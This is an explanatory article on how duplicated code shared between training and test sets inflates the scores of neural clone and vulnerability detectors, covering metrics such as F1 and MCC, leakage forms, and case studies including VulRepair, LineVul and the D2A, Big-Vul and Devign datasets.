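# Data leakage between training and test sets in neural code models, and how it inflates clone and vulnerability detection scores

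## The two detection tasks, how they are scored, and what counts as leakage

Neural code models are neural networks that take source code as input. Their uses include code clone detection, which looks for pieces of code that copy each other or do the same job, and vulnerability detection, which looks for code that an attacker could exploit. Researchers usually train a model on most of a collection of labelled examples and count its mistakes on the rest. Liu, Lin and colleagues report in *Can Neural Clone Detection Generalize to Unseen Functionalities?* that the best neural clone detectors exceed 90% on the usual measures. Such a score can be too high if the test examples share material with the training examples that they would not share in real use. Researchers call this overlap data leakage.

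### Do two fragments do the same job?

A clone detector receives two fragments of code, usually whole functions, and returns yes if they are clones and no if they are not. Liu and colleagues give an example of two C functions that compute x to the power n. One calls itself on half the exponent and squares the result, while the other loops through the binary digits of n and multiplies. The correct answer is yes because the functions compute the same thing, even though they have hardly any lines in common.

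Svajlenko and Roy (2020), in *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking*, set out the four types of clone that the field uses:

- In a Type 1 clone the fragments are identical apart from white space, layout and comments, as when a developer pastes a function and reformats it.
- In a Type 2 clone names and literal values may differ as well. The developer has renamed a variable, say.
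- In a Type 3 clone the developer has also added, removed or changed whole statements.
- In a Type 4 clone the text differs and only the behaviour is the same or similar, as with a recursive and an iterative merge sort.

Only the first two types have sharp definitions. Researchers disagree on how much text a Type 3 pair must share, and on whether a bubble sort and a merge sort, which produce the same sorted list by different methods, are clones at all. Papers on neural detectors therefore tend to use the term "semantic clones" for pairs that do the same job with little text in common. Older tools that match tokens or syntax trees have limited success with these pairs, so researchers turned to neural networks. A typical neural detector converts each fragment into a vector (a list of numbers), measures how similar the two vectors are, and reports a clone if the similarity passes a threshold.

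### Does a function contain a security flaw?

A vulnerability detector should flag a C function that copies a name received over the network into a 64-byte buffer without checking the name's length. A longer name overwrites neighbouring memory, which an attacker can exploit. The detector should not flag the repaired version, which has one added line that rejects long names.

*Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) framed vulnerability detection as a yes-or-no question about one function at a time, where much earlier work had judged whole files or applications. A vulnerable function and its repaired version form a patch pair. The two versions are hard to tell apart because many repairs only adjust a buffer size, correct a data type or add a check, as *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) observes. Most labels come from project histories. Dataset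 builders look for commits (recorded changes to a project's code) that fix a flaw, and mark the earlier version of each changed function as vulnerable. This rule mislabels a fair number of functions.

### The main datasets

Six datasets account for most of the scores in this field, two for clones and four for vulnerabilities.

- BigCloneBench holds about eight million clone pairs from 25,000 open-source Java projects, all of them implementations of 43 chosen functionalities, or programming tasks, according to Svajlenko and Roy, in *Evaluating Clone Detection Tools with BigCloneBench*; in 98% of the pairs the two fragments share less than half their text.
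- OJClone consists of student solutions to 104 programming problems, 500 for each, which *Convolutional Neural Networks over Tree Structures for Programming Language Processing* (2014) first used for sorting programs by problem; clone researchers count two solutions to the same problem as a clone.
- Big-Vul is a collection of C and C++ functions that Fan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, built from the public CVE catalogue of known flaws and the code changes linked to it.
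- Devign, which shares its name with Zhou and colleagues' detector, has 27,318 C functions from two projects, QEMU and FFmpeg, and also comes as part of CodeXGLUE, a package of benchmarks by Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *CodeXGLUE*.
- DiverseVul, by Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DIVERSEVUL*, has 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 other C and C++ functions from 797 projects.
- PrimeVul is Ding and colleagues' attempt at a cleaner benchmark, with 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign functions that they drew from Big-Vul, DiverseVul and two similar collections, then relabelled and stripped of duplicates.

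The older datasets are still in use. *One Model, Many Skills* (2026), a paper on training one model for several code tasks, uses the CodeXGLUE versions of Devign and BigCloneBench, while *Mitigating fix reversal* (November 2026) mainly uses PrimeVul.

### Training, validation and test sets

Most recent detectors start from a language model already trained on a huge body of code and text, a stage called pretraining. Researchers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. Ding and colleagues, for instance, fine-tuned five open models for vulnerability detection, ranging from 60 million to 7 billion parameters.

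Researchers divide the labelled examples into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation set to make decisions along the way, such as which round of training produced the best version of the model, so that they don't have to use the test set for those decisions. They then compute the final score on the test set.

A random split assigns samples to the training, validation and test sets by chance, regardless of their project, commit or date. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) describes a random division into 80% training, 10% validation and 10% test data as the standard set-up in vulnerability research. Lu and colleagues split Devign this way because its creators had published no official split. In the same package, however, they split the 104 programming problems by problem, with 64 for training, 16 for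 validation and 24 for testing, so that no test problem occurs in training. The two kinds of split test quite different abilities, and a reader can't tell from the score alone which one was used.

### Precision, recall, F1 and MCC

Every answer of a yes-or-no detector falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. True positives (TP) are correct yeses, false positives (FP) are false alarms, false negatives (FN) are missed cases and true negatives (TN) are correct noes. The usual scores are ratios of these counts:

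- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that are right.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real cases that the detector finds.
- F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), the harmonic mean of precision and recall.
- MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). It runs from −1 to 1, and guessing gives about 0.

Papers print F1 either as a fraction or as a percentage, so 0.67 and 67% are the same score.

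F1 leaves out true negatives, so it depends heavily on how common positives are in the test set. A detector that labels every example positive, regardless of the code, has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of positives, p. Its F1 is therefore 2p / (1 + p).

| Data | Share of positives | F1 of always answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| BigCloneBench, first release | 95.8% | 0.98 |
| Any balanced test set | 50% | 0.67 |
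| Devign | 45.6% | 0.63 |
| BigCloneBench, filtered version | 26.2% | 0.42 |
| Big-Vul | 5.8% | 0.11 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 |
| PrimeVul test set | 2.7% | 0.05 |

The first release of BigCloneBench had over 6,000,000 true pairs and only 260,000 false ones. The filtered version in *MAGNET* (2025), a paper on a clone detector, has 336,498 true and 947,020 false pairs. In the PrimeVul test set, 695 of the 25,911 functions are vulnerable. Because F1 depends on the share of positive examples, a score of 0.60 would be remarkable on PrimeVul, but on Devign it would be worse than labeling every function vulnerable.

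Trained detectors do end up at this floor. *ANVIL* (2024), a paper on finding flaws without labelled training data, reports results for two well-known detectors, LineVul and LineVD, on a balanced sample of vulnerable and harmless lines from PrimeVul. The best F1 either could reach at any threshold was 66.67%, which they got by flagging every line, with 50% precision and 100% recall. *AEGIS* (2026) also reports the false positive rate, the share of harmless functions that a detector flags, because a detector that always answers yes has a rate of 100%. Such a detector also gets an MCC of 0 by convention, because with no negative answers the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

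A detector's F1 can also fall sharply just because a smaller share of the test functions is vulnerable. On their four projects combined, Zhou and colleagues' detector reached an F1 of 73.26%, with 47% of the functions vulnerable. When they resampled the test data so that only 10% were vulnerable, which they considered closer to industrial reality, F1 fell to 27.25%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, rose slightly, from 72.26% to 75.56%. The lower share of vulnerable functions explains most of this 46-point fall in F1, without any leakage. A detector that kept the recall and false positive rate implied by the original F1 and accuracy would drop to an F1 of about 32% from that change alone.

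Accuracy has the opposite weakness. Ding and colleagues point out that where flaws are rare, a detector can score well by flagging nothing, which gives 97.3% accuracy on the PrimeVul test set. They fine-tuned StarCoder2, a 7-billion-parameter model, on Big-Vul, and it scored 97.09% accuracy and 3.09% F1 on PrimeVul. Its accuracy was therefore lower than that of a detector that flags nothing, and its F1 was lower than that of one that flags everything. The two scores imply that it flagged about 83 functions, about 12 of them correctly, which is around five times the hit rate of picking at random. Few people would want a tool that misses about 683 of 695 flaws, but F1 alone doesn't show that this one did better than chance.

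Ding and colleagues propose two further measures. Their Vulnerability Detection Score is the share of flaws a detector misses when its threshold is set to keep the false positive rate at or below 0.5%, so lower is better. Their pair-wise evaluation counts a pair as correct only if the detector labels both the vulnerable code and its patched version correctly, so a detector that labels everything vulnerable scores zero.

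### Overlap, use and leakage

A test predicts how well a tool will perform in use only if the test code resembles the code the tool will be used on. Allamanis (2019), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, applies this principle to decide when duplicate code belongs in a test set. A code completion tool suggests the next word while a developer types. Developers paste duplicate code instead of typing it, so the tool will rarely have to complete a passage that already exists elsewhere, and a test full of such passages would overstate its performance. A deobfuscation tool restores readable names to code that someone has deliberately scrambled. Such code often contains whole copied libraries, so a test without duplicates would be unrealistic.

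Leakage is overlap between training and test data that raises the score and would be absent in the use the score should predict. Overlap that does not raise the score is therefore not leakage. For example, Ding and colleagues found identical pairs of functions in Big-Vul with one copy labeled "vulnerable" and the other not. If one copy is in the training set and the other in the test set, the model learns the wrong answer from the training copy, and the score is more likely to fall. Ordinarily the labels match, and the overlap raises the score. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) deliberately put 20% of the test data into the fine-tuning data, and F1 rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. As they leaked more, F1 rose further, almost in proportion.

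The first condition means that the same split can be fair for one purpose and leaky for another. If a company has just fixed a flaw and wants to find other places where its developers pasted the same code, its detector should find copies of training functions, so those copies belong in the test set. If the maintainers of one project train a detector on their own history and run it on next month's changes, the training set may include older code from that project but not later code. Chen and colleagues consider a detector that has to work on a project from which it had no training examples, so any project shared between training and test sets is leakage. Similarly, Liu and colleagues expect a good clone detector to recognize two sorting functions as clones even if its training data contained no sorting code. Few would dispute this for a general-purpose tool, but a team that only looks for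 a fixed list of functionalities could reasonably ask for less.

For detectors meant for new code, the overlap takes six forms:

- A test sample has an exact or near copy in the training set, which Allamanis calls a cross-set duplicate.
- The fragments in a test pair carry out a functionality, such as copying a file, for which the training set already held labelled pairs.
- Functions from one software project, with its own names and habits of coding, lie on both sides of the split.
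- One commit repairs the same flaw in several functions, and the split sends some of them to training and others to the test.
- The training set contains code written later than the test code, at worst the repaired version of a function whose vulnerable version is in the test set.
- The body of text used for pretraining already included the test code, or text about it, before anyone made a split.

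These forms of leakage often coincide. Two functions repaired in one commit come from the same project and may be near copies of each other. Removing one kind of overlap therefore usually removes part of another, so researchers cannot attribute the resulting drop in F1 to a single cause.

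## How copied code raises a test score

Collections of source code contain so many copies that a random split almost always puts copies of the same code in both the training and test sets. A detector can then classify some test examples correctly because it memorized their copies during training.

### Why code repeats

Lopes, Maj and colleagues (2017), in *DéjàVu*, compared the files of 4.5 million projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Of 428 million files, only 85 million were distinct. They had already excluded forks, which are the copies of whole projects that GitHub makes when a developer asks for one. Máj (2023), in *Analyzing Large Code Repositories*, a thesis that reprints the study, gives the counts by language:

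| Language | Files | Distinct files | Surplus copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | 72.9 million | 43.7 million | 40% |
| Python | 31.6 million | 9.2 million | 71% |
| C and C++ | 61.6 million | 16.4 million | 73% |
| JavaScript | 261.7 million | 15.6 million | 94% |

These counts cover only files that match byte for byte. In *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub*, a talk on the study, Lopes classed a further 9% of files as similar to another file and only 12% as original.

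Much of the copying is ordinary practice:

- Developers put the full source of a library into their own project, which programmers call vendoring. In JavaScript, 6% of projects included the folder in which the package manager npm stores downloaded libraries, and those folders held almost 70% of all the JavaScript files. Without them, 89% of the remaining files were still copies.
- Frameworks generate the same starting files for every new project. Of 20 near-duplicate Python pairs that the team inspected, 17 came from the web framework Django.
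- Different projects contain successive versions of the same file. One pair came from two releases of the image library libpng.
- Developers copy a file and adapt it. This explained 12 of the 20 pairs in C and C++, the languages of the main vulnerability datasets.
- Some projects descend from a common ancestor without GitHub recording a fork, as with the cryptocurrencies Bitcoin and Dotcoin.

*Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (2026), a paper on software licences, uses "copy-based reuse" to mean copying code directly rather than listing a library as a dependency. *Beyond Dependencies* (2024) measured this kind of reuse across nearly 108 million open-source projects, excluding forks. Only 6.9% of distinct file versions had ever spread to another project, but those that had spread reached more than 20 other projects on average. About 80% of the projects contained at least one file from another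 project. Anyone who collects code project by project will therefore pick up the same popular files many times.

### Where the copies land

Allamanis distinguishes duplicates by the side of the split on which they fall:

- In-train duplicates are copies within the training set. The model sees the same example several times and gives it extra weight.
- In-test duplicates are copies within the test set. Researchers count the same answer several times, which can push the score up or down.
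- Cross-set duplicates, the kind that causes leakage, have a copy on each side, so the model can get the test copy right from memory.

If a function in the test set has copies elsewhere in the dataset, a random split is very likely to put at least one of them in the training set. When 80% of the samples go to training, the chance is 80% for a function with one other copy and 96% for a function with two.

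### The share of a score that comes from repeats

Allamanis derives a formula for the effect of repeats on an average. Let a test set have N samples, of which n are distinct. Distinct sample i appears cᵢ times, and the model's score on it is sᵢ, say 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The measured score is the average over all N samples:

measured score = (1/N) × Σ cᵢsᵢ

Each cᵢ consists of one first appearance and cᵢ − 1 surplus copies, so the sum splits in two:

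measured score = (1/N) × Σ sᵢ + (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − 1)sᵢ

Now let d = (N − n)/N be the duplicated share, the fraction of the test set that consists of surplus copies. The first sum has n terms and n/N = 1 − d. The second covers N − n surplus copies. Writing each sum as an average gives:

measured score = (1 − d) × (average over distinct samples) + d × (average over surplus copies)

Allamanis calls the last average the duplication bias. Subtracting the average over distinct samples from both sides shows how far the measured score is off:

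error = d × (average over surplus copies − average over distinct samples)

Repeated samples raise a score only if the model does better on them than on the rest. For example, a test set might contain ten functions, only eight of them distinct because one appears three times. If the model is right on four of the eight, its score on distinct samples is 50%. If the repeated function is one of those four, the model is right on six of the ten samples, and the measured score is 60%. If it is one of the other four, the measured score is 40%.

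The formula only describes repeats within the set over which researchers take the average. A test set with no internal repeats has d = 0, and the formula then gives an error of zero, even if every function in it also occurs in the training set. Memorising cross-set duplicates is a further effect. It follows the same arithmetic, with q as the share of test samples that have a copy in training:

measured score = (1 − q) × (average over new samples) + q × (average over copied samples)

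Both formulas hold for accuracy and recall, which are averages over a fixed set of samples. F1 is not such an average, so it has to be calculated from the counts of right and wrong answers instead.

### Duplicates in ten code datasets

Allamanis then searched ten public datasets for near-duplicates, meaning files or functions that shared most of their names and literal values. Each dataset's creators had already tried to remove exact copies. The last column below gives the expected share of test samples with a near-duplicate in the training set after a random split that puts 60% of samples in training.

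| Dataset | Unit | Duplicated share d | Test samples with a copy in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java-Small | file | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Python-150k | file | 6.6% | 8.0% |
| Python docstrings v1 | function | 9.2% | 11.2% |
| C#-19 | file | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| Java-Large | file | 20.2% | 24.1% |
| Python Autocomplete | function | 20.3% | 24.5% |
| JavaScript-150k | file | 20.7% | 24.1% |
| Java GitHub Corpus | file | 24.8% | 29.6% |
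| Python docstrings v2 | function | 31.5% | 37.4% |
| Concode (Java) | function | 68.7% | 77.8% |

The last column is higher than d in every row because d leaves out one file from each group of copies. For a pair of identical files, d includes only one, but either can end up in the test set while the other is in training.

Splitting by project removes much of the duplication between training and test sets. In Java-Large, 24.1% of test files had a copy in training when Allamanis split by file, and 8.9% did when he used the creators' own split, which keeps each project on one side. The remaining duplicates are files that occur in more than one project, so a project-disjoint split doesn't replace a search for duplicates. Most clone and vulnerability detectors work on single functions, and Concode, the dataset with by far the most duplicates, also consists of functions. Allamanis suspected that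 the file-based datasets would also show more duplication if they were split into functions.

### What happened when Allamanis removed the copies

To measure how duplicates affect models, Allamanis trained each model on data that still contained them, as other researchers had done, and scored it on the test set with and without the files that duplicated training files. The trained model was the same both times, so differences in training could not explain the gap between the two scores. All the results below use random splits by file.

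| Model and task | Dataset | Metric | With copies | Without copies | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network, predicting the next token | JavaScript-150k | Accuracy | 55.1% | 49.1% | 6.0 points |
| The same network, names only | JavaScript-150k | Accuracy | 17.7% | 8.6% | 9.1 points |
| PHOG, completing names | JavaScript-150k | Accuracy | 61.4% | 48.9% | 12.5 points |
| JsNice, naming variables | JavaScript-150k | Accuracy | 55.0% | 34.4% | 20.6 points |
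| code2vec, naming functions | Java-Large | F1 | 51.0% | 44.7% | 6.3 points |

Removing copies lowered scores on names the most. A name that one project invented is hard to guess unless the training set contains a copy of the file. The simple network's score on names was about twice as high with copies as without them. The code2vec result uses the same metric as most detection papers, and in that result precision fell by 5.9 points and recall by 6.3.

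Allamanis also varied the size of the simple network and found that the gap grew as the network got larger, since a larger network can memorise more. Comparing two models on data with copies can therefore favour the one that memorises better. Deduplicating the training data as well made little difference in most cases. It raised code2vec's F1 on the clean test set from 44.7% to 46.0%, but lowered JsNice's accuracy from 34.4% to 29.4%.

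These results are now mainly of historical interest. None of the models detects clones or vulnerabilities, two of them are not neural networks, and all are tiny by current standards. The design is still good, though, because it changes only the test set.

### A worked example with F1

Copied code can raise a vulnerability detector's score in the same way. Suppose the test set has 100 vulnerable functions, and 20 of them have a copy in the training set. The detector catches all 20 of these and 32 (40%) of the other 80, and it raises 40 false alarms on harmless functions. Researchers who find the copies can delete them from either the test set or the training set. Suppose they delete them from the training set and retrain, and the detector then catches 40% of those 20 functions too and still raises 40 false alarms.

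| | TP | FN | FP | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies present | 52 | 48 | 40 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Copies deleted from the test set | 32 | 48 | 40 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Copies deleted from the training set | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

The detector performs equally well on new code in all three rows. Copies made up a fifth of the vulnerable functions and raised F1 by 10 to 12 points. Evertz and colleagues saw a similar rise when they deliberately leaked the same share of their test data.

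The two clean scores differ because deleting test functions also lowers the share of vulnerable ones. The second row has 80 vulnerable functions for the same 40 false alarms, and F1 falls when positives become rarer. About 2 of the 12 points in that row therefore come from this lower share rather than from memorization.

On a fixed test set, recall usually moves more than precision. Recall is the number of true positives divided by the number of vulnerable functions, which stays at 100. Precision divides the true positives by the number of alarms, which also falls by one each time the detector loses a true positive. In the third row, recall is down 12 points and precision only about 7. When researchers delete copies from the test set, the denominator of recall shrinks too, so recall no longer tends to move more than precision. In the second row, both are down 12 points.

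The example leaves out copies of harmless functions. A detector that has memorized these as harmless produces fewer false alarms, which further raises precision and F1.

### VulRepair: from 44% to 13% or 9%

Overlap was much heavier in a real case from vulnerability repair, a related task in which a model receives a vulnerable function with the faulty lines marked and writes the replacement code. In 2022 Fu and colleagues presented VulRepair, a repair model based on the pretrained code model CodeT5, and reported an exact-match accuracy of 44%. An answer counts as an exact match if one of the model's 50 proposed repairs is identical to the developer's.

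Fu and colleagues had merged two datasets, Big-Vul and CVEfixes, which both draw on the public CVE catalogue and contain many of the same repairs. CVEfixes also contains many internal duplicates. Its duplicate rate of 54% is the highest among the seven datasets in *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025).

Mastropaolo, Nardone and colleagues (2024) replicated VulRepair in *How the Training Procedure Impacts the Performance of Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Patching* and found that 674 training samples also occurred in the test set. When they deleted these samples from the training set and retrained the model, its score dropped substantially. They kept the test set unchanged so that they could compare their result with the published one.

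Yadav and Wilson (2025), in *R+R*, became suspicious when they saw that the model was using information in individual repairs that only the repaired code contained. Of the 1,706 test samples, 1,615 were distinct, and 796 of those also occurred in the training set. They trained VulRepair and three other models six times each on the original data and on two cleaned versions. The scores are mean exact-match accuracies on the split that Fu and colleagues published.

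| Model | Original data | Copies deleted from the test set | Copies deleted from the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulRepair | 40.4% | 13.2% | 8.9% |
| UniXcoder | 41.0% | 9.1% | 4.8% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 38.5% | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| CodeBERT | 33.2% | 8.8% | 5.6% |

VulRepair's score on the original data was slightly below the published 44%. Chance could explain that gap, since its six runs ranged from 35.1% to 43.5%, but variation of that size cannot explain a fall to 13% or 9%. The models' ranking also changed when the copies were removed from the training data, with UniXcoder going from narrowly the best to the worst. Allamanis had warned of this kind of misleading comparison.

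All four models scored higher when Yadav and Wilson deleted the copies from the test set than when they deleted them from the training set. They attribute this to the larger training set, 5,183 samples against 4,387. But the test sets also differ in size, because deleting copies from the test set leaves 819 functions, while deleting them from training keeps all 1,615. If the 796 copied functions are harder to repair than the rest when the model hasn't trained on a copy, including them would also lower the score, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

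Yadav and Wilson do not report the accuracy on the copies alone, but the formula for cross-set duplicates gives a rough estimate. Copies made up 796/1,615 = 49% of the distinct test samples. If VulRepair repaired 13.2% of the new samples, its accuracy on the copies, a, has to satisfy:

0.44 = 0.51 × 0.132 + 0.49 × a

This gives *a* ≈ 0.76, so the model must have reproduced roughly three quarters of the repairs it had already seen. Using the replicated 40.4% instead gives about 68%. Both figures are approximate because the calculation treats separately trained models as one and ignores the 91 repeats within the test set. Even so, copies would account for about 85% of the successes behind the published score.

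Exact comparison also missed some copies. Each sample starts with a label for the type of flaw, and a further 127 test samples matched a training sample in everything except that label. When Yadav and Wilson deleted these from the test set as well, VulRepair's accuracy fell from 13.2% to 10.3%. Mastropaolo and colleagues had not removed such copies when they cleaned their data, and Yadav and Wilson counted 259 test samples in it that still had a copy in the training set.

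Copies can also enter through an earlier round of training. Fu and colleagues trained a later repair model first on general bug fixes and then on vulnerabilities. Yadav and Wilson found 511 of its 1,090 test samples in the bug-fix data. They did not retrain the model, so the effect on its score is unknown.

The copies may also have led researchers to a wrong conclusion about how to train such models. Fu and colleagues had found that general pretraining on code worked better than training on bug fixes first. On the cleaned data, Mastropaolo and colleagues found the opposite. Yadav and Wilson removed duplicates from the bug fixes and also saw a large benefit from training on them. Accuracy rose from 10.3% to 18.7% for VulRepair and from 6.2% to 26.1% for UniXcoder.

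## Duplicated functions in vulnerability datasets

Much of VulRepair's score came from overlap between the two datasets that Fu and colleagues had merged. A single dataset can contain just as many duplicated functions. Their number depends on how the dataset's builders collected the functions, and their effect on a detector's score depends on what else the detector can learn from the data.

### How each collection method creates copies

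People who build vulnerability datasets from repair commits often label the unchanged functions nearby as harmless. *BioDefect* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on bugs in bioinformatics software, follows three functions, A, B and C, through successive repairs in one project. When the developers repair B, the dataset gains B as defective and A and C as harmless. When they later repair C, the dataset gains C again, now as defective, and A again as harmless. The dataset then contains two identical copies of A, which a random split may divide between the training and test sets, and two identical copies of C with contradictory labels.

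For their own dataset, Xu and colleagues took only the repaired functions from each commit and drew the harmless ones from two releases of each program, one for the training set and one for the test set. But this split brings copies back. For the program Scanpy, the harmless training functions are all 941 functions of version 1.9.0, and the test set is all 941 functions of version 1.9.1. Any function that the developers did not change between those releases is therefore in both sets. The training copies are all labelled "harmless", so they help the detector on the 878 harmless test functions and mislead it on the 63 defective ones. A Scanpy developer who checks each new release would have the same overlap, but someone who runs the detector on unfamiliar code would not.

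Two commits can also fix the same flaw. In the CodeXGLUE version of Devign, Ding and colleagues found two QEMU commits that addressed the same CVE. The dataset included the vulnerable function once for each commit, with one copy in the training set and the other in the test set.

Croft and colleagues inspected 30 groups of duplicates from each of four datasets. In the three datasets of real code, they found successive versions of the same function, identical functions under different names, and small functions that differ only slightly, such as one that starts a process and one that stops it.

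One of these datasets, D2A, has far more copies than the other two. Zheng, Pujar and colleagues (2021) built it from the warnings of a static analyser, a program that searches code for likely flaws without running it. They ran the analyser on six large projects before and after each bug-fixing commit. They labelled a warning a real flaw if it disappeared after the commit and a false alarm if it remained. This gave more than 1.3 million examples, each with details of the suspected bug.

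Many of these examples become identical when researchers keep only the function around each warning. A function with warnings on five lines appears five times, and it can appear again for every later commit the analyser scans. Two of the six projects, FFmpeg and its fork Libav, also share code. Croft and colleagues found that each distinct function in D2A had 57 duplicates on average, and that over 94% of the dataset consisted of Type 1 clones.

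Juliet, the fourth dataset, contains generated code. The US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software made Juliet's 64,099 small test cases to check static analysers, according to *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026). Researchers also train detectors on it, partly because its labels are almost always right (*ROMEO*, 2021). The generator produces new cases by slightly changing the control flow, function calls or literal values of old ones, and many cases share the same repaired statement.

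Preprocessing can also create duplicates after the data is collected. Some early detectors reduced functions to slices, the statements connected to a suspicious operation, and replaced specific names with general tokens. Different functions can then become the same input. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) measured this on the FFmpeg and QEMU functions of Devign. Only 0.2% of the raw samples were duplicates, but the share rose to 20–22% after the preprocessing used by three published detectors.

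### LineVul with and without the copies

Croft and colleagues measured how these copies affect detection scores. They trained LineVul, a detector built on the pretrained code model CodeBERT, five times on each of the four datasets, using random splits in the usual 80:10:10 proportions. They searched for near-duplicates with Allamanis's tool, which they adjusted to accept shorter samples. Two functions counted as duplicates only if they had the same label, because a detector needs to tell the two halves of a patch pair apart. They then compared the scores with and without cross-set duplicates in the test set.

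In the table, "unique" means that a function has no near-duplicate with the same label anywhere in the dataset. Croft and colleagues report MCC rather than F1, so the F1 values here are calculated from their average precision and recall.

| Dataset | Functions | Unique share | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 188,636 | 0.830 | 0.920 → 0.922 | 0.765 → 0.762 | 0.835 → 0.834 | 0.830 → 0.829 |
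| Devign | 27,318 | 0.899 | 0.680 → 0.651 | 0.428 → 0.399 | 0.525 → 0.495 | 0.284 → 0.244 |
| D2A | 1,295,623 | 0.021 | 0.961 → 0.741 | 0.630 → 0.049 | 0.761 → 0.092 | 0.774 → 0.141 |
| Juliet | 253,002 | 0.163 | 0.939 → 0.962 | 0.945 → 0.799 | 0.942 → 0.873 | 0.909 → 0.814 |

The duplicated share therefore ranges from 10% in Devign to 98% in D2A. The paper's abstract gives a range of 17–99%, which does not match its table. The drops in MCC on Devign, D2A and Juliet were statistically significant, but the change on Big-Vul was not.

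Recall fell more than precision on these three datasets. Removing a correctly flagged copy from the test set eliminates one true positive but leaves the missed flaws and false alarms among the other functions. If the misses outnumber the false alarms, recall falls more. On Juliet, precision rose, which means that removing the copies eliminated proportionally more false alarms than true positives.

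A dataset's share of duplicates does not reliably predict how much scores fall when they are removed. Juliet has eight times Devign's share of duplicates, but MCC fell by 10% on Juliet and 14% on Devign. One likely reason is that Juliet's remaining test cases still come from the same generator and follow the same patterns, so a detector that has learned those patterns can still score well.

### Why D2A collapsed

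With 57 duplicates per function, a random split is almost certain to put at least one copy of a duplicated function in the training set. About 98% of D2A's test functions therefore have a near-duplicate in training. The formula for copied samples gives a rough idea of how LineVul treated them. If copies are as common among vulnerable functions as in the whole dataset, the recall on copied functions, *a*, has to satisfy:

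0.630 = 0.021 × 0.049 + 0.979 × a

This gives *a* ≈ 0.64. LineVul detected almost two thirds of the vulnerable functions that had appeared in some form in its training data, and about one in twenty of the others.

The second figure is imprecise because so little of the test set remains. The test set is a tenth of D2A, or about 130,000 functions, of which about 2,700 are unique. Only 1.44% of the whole dataset is vulnerable, so each clean test set may have contained only a few dozen vulnerable functions. Even so, a fall in recall from 63% to 5% across five runs is far too large to be due to chance.

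Memorisation was especially useful on D2A for two reasons. First, Croft and colleagues removed conflicting labels before they measured the effect of duplicates. In the raw data, 47% of the functions had an exact copy with the opposite label, and as a result LineVul classified every function as harmless. Once the harmless entries were removed from these conflicting groups, an exact copy in the training set always had the same label as its copy in the test set. Second, most of the vulnerable labels that Croft and colleagues checked by hand were wrong, which left the detector little to learn except the labels themselves, since a model can memorise wrong labels that may follow no pattern in the code.

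Conflicting copies also lowered the score on Juliet, where the same helper function can appear in both the vulnerable and the repaired part of a test case. When Croft and colleagues removed the conflicts but kept the other duplicates, LineVul's MCC rose from 0.910 to 0.999.

### Why Big-Vul did not move

Removing duplicates lowered LineVul's recall on Big-Vul by only 0.3 points, which is puzzling because 17% of Big-Vul's functions have a near-duplicate with the same label. After a random split, at least four fifths of these should have a copy in the training set, or about 14% of the test set. If that share also held for the vulnerable functions, and if LineVul had detected every copied one, removing them should have lowered recall by almost four points.

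The copies may be mostly non-vulnerable functions. Big-Vul includes the unchanged functions from every file that a fix changed, and 94% of its functions are non-vulnerable. Removing non-vulnerable copies that the detector had classified correctly would not change precision or recall.

Better evidence supports another explanation, which is that LineVul may recognise Big-Vul's vulnerable functions by a feature that new and copied functions share. *Multitask-based Evaluation of Open-Source LLM on Software Vulnerability* (2024) reports an F1 of 0.90 when reproducing LineVul on Big-Vul, close to the published 0.91. F1 was still about 0.85 when the researchers removed blank lines or comments, but it fell to 0.40 when they trimmed the spaces at the beginning and end of each line. The same trimming reduced the F1 of UniXcoder, another pretrained code model, from 0.86 to 0.26. In C and C++ these spaces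 do not affect what a program does, so they cannot make a function vulnerable. F1 most likely fell because Big-Vul's vulnerable and harmless functions differ in their layout.

A much simpler model also does well on Big-Vul. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024), a classifier given only how many times each word occurred in a function, not the word order, reached an F1 of 0.86. The same method reached 0.62 on Devign, slightly below the score for labeling every function vulnerable, and 0.11 on DiverseVul.

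If a giveaway like this works equally well on new and copied functions, the difference between the two averages in the formula is zero, and removing the copies doesn't change the score. LineVul's steady score on Big-Vul is therefore not evidence that the dataset is sound.

### Counting exact copies in the test set

Ding and colleagues counted how many vulnerable functions in the test set have an exact copy in the training set. They compared each one with all training samples, ignoring differences in spacing. They used published splits for Big-Vul and CodeXGLUE, and made random splits of 80%, 10% and 10% for CVEfixes and DiverseVul.

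| Dataset | Vulnerable test functions with an exact copy in training |
|---|---|
| CVEfixes | 18.9% |
| Big-Vul | 12.7% |
| DiverseVul | 3.3% |
| CodeXGLUE (Devign) | 0.6% |
| PrimeVul | 0.0% |

DiverseVul still contained duplicates after Chen and colleagues removed exact copies. They computed each function's MD5 hash, a short string that is the same for identical texts, and discarded any function whose hash had already occurred. But they did not standardise the text first, so functions that differed only by a space, as in `if (n>64)` and `if (n > 64)`, had different hashes and were both kept.

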